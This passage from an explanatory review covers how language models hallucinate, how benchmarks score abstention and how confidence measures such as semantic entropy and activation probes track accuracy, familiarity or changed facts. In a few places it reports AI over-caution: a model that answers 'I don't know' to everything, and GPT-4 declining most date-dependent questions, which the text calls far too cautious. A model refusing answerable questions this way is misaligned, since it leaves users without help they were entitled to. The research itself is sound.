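The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison also suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini chose well when to decline. It declined about half the questions, which would have lost it about half its right answers if it had chosen them at random, but it got nearly as many right as o4-mini. This is only suggestive, because the two models may know different things. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

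The scoring argument explains why wrong answers survive the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining, with the theorem on facts that appear only once in the training text. The proof rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. One can turn any language model into a true-or-false classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, this classifier will make many mistakes, and the model's own error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's. For facts of this kind, the theorem gives a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

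$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at one particular threshold. $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. If that number varies between questions, $W$ is the smallest one. With 100 million examples, 20% of them containing a fact that appears only once, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − $\delta$, or about 18% for a calibrated model.

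A model can avoid errors if the last term, $\delta$, is large. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large $\delta$. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. Later training doesn't have to keep it small, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have just been pretrained. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and declined all others would never hallucinate.

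Others disagree about the cause or how to fix it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents Kalai and colleagues' explanation alongside two others. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This does not contradict Kalai and colleagues, since a model that does not give the true answer can decline to answer instead of giving a false one. The other attributes the problem to training on human feedback, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Such training could produce confident errors even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from that scoring.

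Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 50% implies a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Testers could vary the target and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises, without ever asking for a percentage.

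The main objection is that models can also be too cautious. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. The proposal partly addresses this, since right answers still earn points and a model that declines every question earns none. It doesn't settle how high the target should be, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, warns that a different remedy, penalizing "I don't know" less during pretraining, might make models worse overall, because researchers do not fully understand why the present method works so well.

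### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the *AA-Omniscience* test on this principle for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions, which GPT-5 generated from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The models answer closed-book, under instructions that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

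If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted replies, the two main scores are

$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, although the prompt does not include this information.

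Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly and 37 incorrectly, and declines 6. Its index is 57 − 37 = 20. Its "hallucination rate" is 37/43, or 86%, which is the share of questions it answered wrongly out of those it didn't answer correctly. A rate this high doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were false, because it leaves out the 57 correct ones. The model was wrong on 37% of all the questions and 39% of those it attempted.

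A lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. If another model got 20 right and 37 wrong and declined 43, it would make as many errors, but its rate would be 37/80, or 46%, and its index would be −17.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, as Soule's objection would suggest. Jackson and colleagues point out this weakness and consider halving the penalty, which would lower the implied confidence target to one third. Even the most cautious model tested declined only 58% of the questions.

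By 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next table compares two of these models with two from 2025. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published ones.

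| Model | Leaderboard | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | ~49% | 81% | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | ~22% | 26% | ~−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | ~22% | ~69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | ~59% | ~5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable 5.1's is about 69%. Fable 5.1's rate is higher because it answered far more questions correctly, which left fewer for it to decline. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but also gave far fewer wrong answers, so it has the higher index.

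The two leaderboards use different sets of questions, so we cannot simply subtract one index from the other. But the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so that change does not explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 54. There is also little sign that models had memorised the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, the average index on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

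The benchmark provides little evidence about outdated knowledge. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original version concerned information that first became available in 2025. The benchmark also scores outdated answers the same as answers the model invented.

### Questions that call for an abstention

Other tests include questions that a model should decline to answer, whatever it has learned. An early example is SelfAware, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Şenol and colleagues describe it as a dataset that pairs answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, for instance because they are speculative or science has not settled them. Yin and colleagues tested twenty models and automatically detected expressions of uncertainty in their replies. A model can do well on such questions by recognising their type, even if it cannot identify gaps in its own knowledge.

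*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing necessary details or outdated answers. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A reply can count as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds a suitable caveat. The main measure is recall, the share of the unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

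The models, mostly from 2024, did very well on some datasets and failed almost completely on others. Larger Llama models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from, training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

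Reasoning does not always have this effect. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The two findings concern different models and different kinds of question. Reasoning may help a model detect when it cannot recall a fact. Training that rewards definite solutions, however, may make it more likely to fill in missing details of a problem.

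The "Stale" category in AbstentionBench is based on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable if its correct answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. Models that were more accurate on FreshQA tended to abstain less on these questions. A model without newer information cannot identify which answers have changed, but it can warn that its answer to this kind of question may be out of date. The more accurate models evidently gave such warnings less often.

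Şenol and colleagues used both kinds of test on the same models in August 2026. Their 3,000 questions concern invented people and things, events after the training cutoff, obscure facts, and documents with the relevant passage blanked out. Unlike the questions in SelfAware, many of these have definite answers that the model is unlikely to know. The researchers measured how often each model declined or hedged, and computed the ECE for the answers it gave without hedging.

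| Model | Declined or hedged | ECE of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 0.37 |

Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated. Across all 14 models, the correlation was 0.33 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.67), so a moderate link remains possible. The exact values are uncertain because the automatic classifier understated the share of declined or hedged replies, by about 14 percentage points in a sample that people checked, and missed many hedged replies. The ECE values are also higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because half of the questions had no answer that could count as correct. Even so, Claude 4.5 Haiku's caution would protect a user from many false answers, but it would not make the model's stated confidence in its other answers reliable.

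## What does a model's confidence measure?

The tests so far show how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not what information that confidence is based on. The three main possibilities are how familiar the subject is, how strongly the model's possible answers concentrate on one of them (output consistency), and whether the answer is correct. These usually go together. A model trained on thousands of pages about Paris will recognise the name, call it the capital of France every time, and be right. They diverge when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, or when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

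### Familiarity with the subject

Before a model starts to answer, its activations can indicate whether a name is familiar to it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few components from a large learned set. Across all four types, one component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The second was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men".

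To test whether these components affect what the model does, the researchers strengthened them artificially. Each component corresponds to a direction $d$ in the space of activations, so one can replace the activations $x$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the "unknown" component strengthened, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model normally declined, but with the "known" component strengthened it invented an answer. Over the whole set of questions, however, strengthening that component reduced refusals only slightly.

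The "unknown" component seems to work partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for those layers to retrieve facts about it. These interventions were strong, about twice the usual size of the activations, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 2B also made poor use of the signal when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, tending to favour "yes" even for unknown names.

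Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced the internal steps that produce its replies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Circuits that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model declines by default, and that a familiar subject activates features that inhibit this response.

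This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it is asked for. Recognising the name suppresses "I don't know", and the model may then invent an answer. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to have this effect. Familiarity can therefore help a model decline questions about people who do not exist, but it is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know about famous people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish models, also distinguishes familiarity with a name from the reliability of the answers.

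### Output consistency

The entropy that Kadavath and colleagues used to measure output consistency treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with this by measuring semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model compares them in pairs, and two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
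3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$ to question $x$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Low entropy, calculated after merging answers that mean the same thing, means the model's answers mostly agree in meaning. In one example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, while merging the first two lowers it to 0.33.

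Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. For these models, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Suppose the town pool closes at 9 pm, and we ask two models ten times each when it closes.

| | Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
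| First model | "9 pm" and "at nine in the evening" (4 in all), "8 pm" (3), "10 pm" (2), "7 pm" (1) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Second model | "8 pm" (10) | 10 | 0 |

For the first model, the calculation is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, so 1.28 is a clear sign of uncertainty. For the second model, it is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. This model may have learned the wrong time from an inaccurate directory, but it is scored as certain, just as it would be if it had answered "9 pm" ten times.

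Despite this gap, semantic entropy works fairly well on ordinary questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples, while the classifier has to be trained on them and did worse when they came from a different kind of question. But the method can group answers wrongly. When a model's answers dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and indicated uncertainty.

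Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from one random sample to the next. They call these confabulations, using the word more narrowly than to mean any invented answer. For example, a model may name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one attempt and a similar but wrong one in the next. The researchers say the method is not suited to consistent errors learned from the training data.

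*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) helps explain this limit by dividing the total uncertainty about an answer into two parts. Semantic entropy measures the first, which is the spread of answers from a single model. The second is uncertainty about the model itself, because different weights might fit the training text equally well yet produce different answers. Estimating it would require averaging over many possible sets of weights, which is very hard with billions of parameters. Even that would miss some errors, because the models would all agree if each had learned from the mistaken directory that the pool closes at 8 pm.

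### Looking for a signal of correctness

A third possibility is that a model's activations indicate whether its answer is correct, separately from how often it would repeat that answer. The question-only probes of Cencerrado and colleagues provide some evidence. The researchers recorded a model's activations at the last token of each trivia question. They averaged these separately for the questions that the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages:

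$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The score for a new question measures how far the model's activations lie in the direction $w$. About 2,560 training questions were enough to match the results from the full set of nearly 50,000.

They compared this probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text-only predictor, which learned from the same record of right and wrong answers but saw only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of each question. They trained the probe and the text-only predictor on trivia alone. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested.

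| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8k | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

For the five smaller models, the text-only predictor did better than the probe on trivia, but the probe did better in all but one case on the three new sets of factual questions. The activations therefore contained information that the text-only predictor did not get from the question. That information may not be about correctness itself, and some of it looks like familiarity. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest-scoring ones were for less famous people,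 such as the actor Jim Carter. One of the highest-scoring errors was the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, which the model got wrong by ten years.

The probe also tended to give very low scores to questions a model answered with "I don't know", lower than to questions it tried to answer and got wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe may be measuring confidence. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2B, where a single component predicted whether the coming answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.73. The same component responds to news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it appears to represent that something is unknown rather than that an answer is wrong.

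*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) provides stronger evidence for a separate signal. The researchers trained one probe on the model's activations to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, so the activations sometimes indicated the correct option when the model chose a wrong one. But the researchers trained new probes for each benchmark, so the first probe may have learned regularities in that benchmark's questions rather than found knowledge the model had failed to use. Only tests on subjects far from the training questions can distinguish these explanations.

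### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy. They then tested whether the resulting confidence followed accuracy or output consistency.

The questions were multiple-choice and came from three collections: MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 exam questions on subjects from law to physics), MedMCQA (about 120,000 medical questions) and 120,000 arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets in all. The models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, so the researchers could compute both quantities exactly from the probabilities of the options. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability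 it gives to the correct option. With $M$ options and entropy $H$, its output consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its output consistency is 0.88, whichever option it prefers. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is one of the others.

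Before training the models, the researchers asked them for the percentage chance that they would answer each question correctly. They then added a probe to the end of each model and trained it, together with a small set of extra weights, to reduce the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy, a method similar to P(IK) training. They repeated the training five times for every model and dataset, and kept whole topics back for testing. For example, the held-out topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin in medicine, and multiplication by a one-digit number in arithmetic.

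Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics, and every model improved on every dataset. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the second comes from a probe.

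Whether a trained model's confidence followed accuracy or output consistency more closely depended on the questions. After training on medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency on held-out medical topics. After training on arithmetic, the correlations on held-out problems were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all five datasets. The next table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with output consistency, averaged over models, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely.

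| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but output consistency on everything else. In models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, confidence tracked output consistency even on new topics from the same dataset.

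A plot of confidence against accuracy on the medical questions is U-shaped. Confidence was high on questions that the model reliably got right, but also on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the result of blind guessing among four options, although accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

We should expect this pattern if a model cannot tell its consistent errors from its consistent successes. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives one option 97% and each of the others 1%, and that its preferred option is correct on 80 of them. If nothing distinguishes the other 20, the model minimizes squared error by predicting its average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 78%, for all 100 questions. To predict less than 25% for one of the 20 errors, it would need some sign that its preferred option was probably wrong.

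The models' confidence began to follow the consistency of their outputs early in training. With more training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. The models had apparently learned which training questions they got wrong, without learning how to recognise an error.

Yax and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each test question was to the training questions. As similarity fell, confidence tended to move away from accuracy and toward output consistency, with a correlation of 0.49. But 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions are arithmetic problems, which resemble one another far more than questions about history or medicine do. It is therefore unclear how similar a factual question must be to the training data for a model's confidence to reflect its accuracy.

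A probe at the end of the model might simply copy output consistency from the answer probabilities, which the model computes at that point, so the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed output consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. On arithmetic, confidence now tracked accuracy only slightly better than it tracked output consistency. Information about output consistency is evidently available well before the model produces an answer, while the information needed to track accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

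Yax and colleagues describe output consistency as first-person information, because the model gets it from its own internal state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer, who learns from a record of results which subjects a model is good at. This fits Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding that one model can learn to predict another's success about as well as its own. Yax and colleagues also note Caziot and Mamassian's 2021 finding that people's confidence in what they see follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

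These results come from one study of small models, compressed to fit on a single chip and tested without reasoning or free-form answers. Larger models may do better. The study also did not measure the models' familiarity with each subject. A model is likely to answer more consistently on subjects that appeared often in its training text, so some of the apparent response to output consistency could be a response to familiarity.

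### Errors that a model makes consistently

If a model's confidence on unfamiliar material mainly reflects how consistent its answers are, it will help most with errors that vary from one attempt to the next and least with errors the model repeats. Asking again does not reveal a repeated error, and choosing the most common of ten answers keeps it.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. How far this is true probably depends on the training text. If the pool's closing time appeared only in the mistaken directory, nothing in the model's weights could indicate that 8 pm is wrong. If the correct time also appeared somewhere, the weights might retain a trace of it, which would be consistent with the results of *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap*. A probe might find that trace, but there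 is little evidence so far that probes for correctness work on subjects unlike those they were trained on.

It is also unclear how common consistent errors are. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors make up a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds. They did not count consistent errors directly, and the models they tested date from 2023. As models learn more facts and guess less, consistent errors could become a larger share of the remaining errors.

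Confidence measures are likely to miss stale beliefs, which models often learn from good sources. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on six models: semantic entropy and a probe trained to detect false statements. Both were close to chance at identifying facts that had changed since training, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57.

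## Can confidence reveal that a fact has changed?

As Liu, Cao and Li put it in *RAG or Learning?*, pretraining ties a model to a fixed snapshot of the world. A closed-book model therefore has no information about later events, which limits how well any confidence measure could reveal that a fact has changed.

No method that examines only the model can determine whether a particular fact has changed since its training text ended. Suppose two towns are identical until that day, and a month later one council cuts the pool's hours while the other keeps them the same. The training text is the same in both cases, so the model has the same weights. It will therefore give the same answer about the pool, with the same confidence and internal activations.

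A model can still estimate how likely a change is. It may have learned that pools often revise their hours, that this one was losing money, or that the council had already voted for cuts starting in September. Such an estimate can be useful, but it is a forecast and will be wrong whenever the unlikely outcome occurs.

The limit applies to the actual end of the training data, which may be later than the developer says. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. A question can also reveal the change, for example by asking why the pool now closes earlier.

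### How calibration worsens in an unchanged model

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on the day its training data end. It gives 70 right answers with 100% confidence and 30 wrong answers with 0% confidence. Over the next few years, the facts change and 20 of the 70 right answers become wrong. The model still gives the same answers with the same confidence.

| | When training ends | After 20 facts have changed |
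|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 1 | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.80 still looks respectable, but it is above 0.5 only because the model has lower confidence in the 30 answers that were wrong from the start. Its confidence in the other 70 answers is 100% whether or not the fact has changed, so the AUROC for telling changed facts from unchanged ones is 0.5. A model can therefore score well on a mixed set of questions even if its confidence doesn't help identify outdated answers.

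Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured this effect in T5. They took 322 date-dependent questions from real web searches and graded the model's closed-book answers twice, once against the correct answers from 2018 and once against those from 2021. The correct answer had changed for about half of the questions. T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4%, and its ECE doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.82 to 0.77.

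A confidence threshold could be set so that 55% of T5's answers above it were right in 2018, but only 27% of the answers above that threshold were right by the standards of 2021. T5 is a very old model, but this effect does not depend on its age.

### Newer tests with changed answers

Researchers have built benchmarks for questions whose answers change. An early one is FreshQA, the source of the "Stale" questions in AbstentionBench. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced it with 600 questions, some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises, and a promise to update the answers regularly.

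More recent tests focus on facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, searched six German statutes for amended provisions and had a language model write questions that the old and new versions answer differently. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email is enough. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed far worse on questions of this kind.

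Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, in *Facts Fade Fast*, created two similar sets of medical questions. According to a summary by Prior and colleagues, eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, performed much worse when a question required the up-to-date medical verdict, and often gave the outdated one. Both studies show that models repeat outdated answers in fields where this can do harm, but these findings alone do not establish whether the models' confidence would have warned anyone.

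### Adjusting confidence for the passage of time

Because a model cannot know about the change itself, Zhang and Choi tried to predict how long each fact would stay true. They trained a separate, smaller model on timelines from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For a given question $q$ and answer $a$, it gives a probability for each of 13 possible durations $d$, from seconds to centuries. If the time since training is $m$, they multiply the original confidence $c$ by the probability that the fact lasts at least that long:

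$$c_m = c \sum_{d \ge m} P(d \mid q, a).$$

Suppose T5 is 90% sure which team a basketball player belongs to, and the duration model gives a 40% chance that such a fact lasts three years or more. Three years after training, the adjusted confidence is 36%. For a player's birthplace, it would stay near 90%.

This adjustment cut T5's ECE in 2021 from 0.265 to 0.131. That is close to the 0.116 that Zhang and Choi obtained by looking up which answers had actually changed and setting the confidence in those to zero. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, since lowering it by the same amount for every answer, with the average reduction unchanged, brought the ECE down to 0.180. The adjustment did little to help pick out the wrong answers, and T5's AUROC stayed at 0.77. The AUROC of a second system, which looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, rose slightly, from 0.63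 to 0.65.

Zhang and Choi also asked GPT-4, then new, the same questions. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79% of those whose answers had not. If we treat declining as a yes-or-no signal of change, its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.79)/2 = 0.58. GPT-4 had presumably seen plenty of text from 2021, so many of these changes happened before its training data ended. It seems to have been declining a type of question, and it was far too cautious.

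Recognising whether a question's answer is likely to change can still help. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to separate evergreen questions from mutable ones, and report in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* that its output improves estimates of whether a model knows an answer.

### A probe trained on changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a model's activations contain a separate signal for whether a fact has changed since training, and that ordinary confidence measures miss it for structural reasons.

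The study uses 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation, and who owns a company. Every question names a year between 2010 and 2026. The correct answers, with the exact date each person or owner took over, come from Wikidata as of 27 April 2026. The six models, which include Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, are small (2 to 9 billion parameters) and long superseded. Their cutoffs, according to the study, lie between September 2022 and June 2024.

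The researchers sorted the answers into five main classes. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff they put at September 2022.

| Class | Correct holder took over after the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | No | The correct holder | Carney chaired the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba owned Dynabook in 2020 (in fact Sharp) |
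| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (in fact Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf governs Pennsylvania in 2024 (in fact Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that never held the post | Bilić coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (in fact Jelavić) |

The names of these classes are a little misleading, because the most obvious kind of stale belief, such as the pool's old closing time, counts as "obsolete current" rather than "stale recall". Answers classed as "stale recall" were already out of date when the training data ended. For example, Tuchel had left Paris Saint-Germain before September 2022. The study's main confidence figures are for stale recall and may not hold for answers that were correct at the cutoff.

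To look for a signal of change, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations $h$ at the first meaningful token of the model's answer:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The researchers reserved a fifth of the facts for testing. They trained a probe at every layer of each model and reported the best one, though the choice of layer mattered little because neighbouring layers gave almost the same results.

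The next table compares the probe's AUROC with that of other methods, averaged over the six models. AUROC here measures how well a method distinguishes changed facts from unchanged ones.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin between the most likely tokens | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to detect false statements | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.54 |
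| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Small neural network trained on the change labels | 0.82 |
| Linear probe trained on the change labels | 0.89 |

The linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 for the larger Gemma 2 model to 0.95 for Llama 2. The two trained probes, listed last in the table, scored much higher than the other methods, but they were also the only ones trained on examples of changed facts.

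### Why entropy does so badly at this task

In the study, the average entropy was 1.12 for stable correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations. The models were thus less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones, and least certain of invented ones. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.53 for entropy.

Part of the explanation is that averages hide the overlap in entropy between stale recalls and stable correct answers. With a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale recalls passed as acceptable. The share ranged from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen2.5, although Qwen2.5 gave only 18 stale recalls. About 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median stable correct answer. This figure would be 50% if entropy carried no information, so entropy helps somewhat to distinguish the two groups.

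The more important reason is that the AUROCs compare all the changed facts with all the unchanged ones, and the models got most of the unchanged ones wrong too. Llama 2 gave the correct holder for only 279 of about 2,020 unchanged cases. It named an earlier holder in 130 and gave other wrong answers in the remaining 1,611, which the researchers used to train the probe but did not analyse. The six models each answered between 8% and 24% of the unchanged cases correctly.

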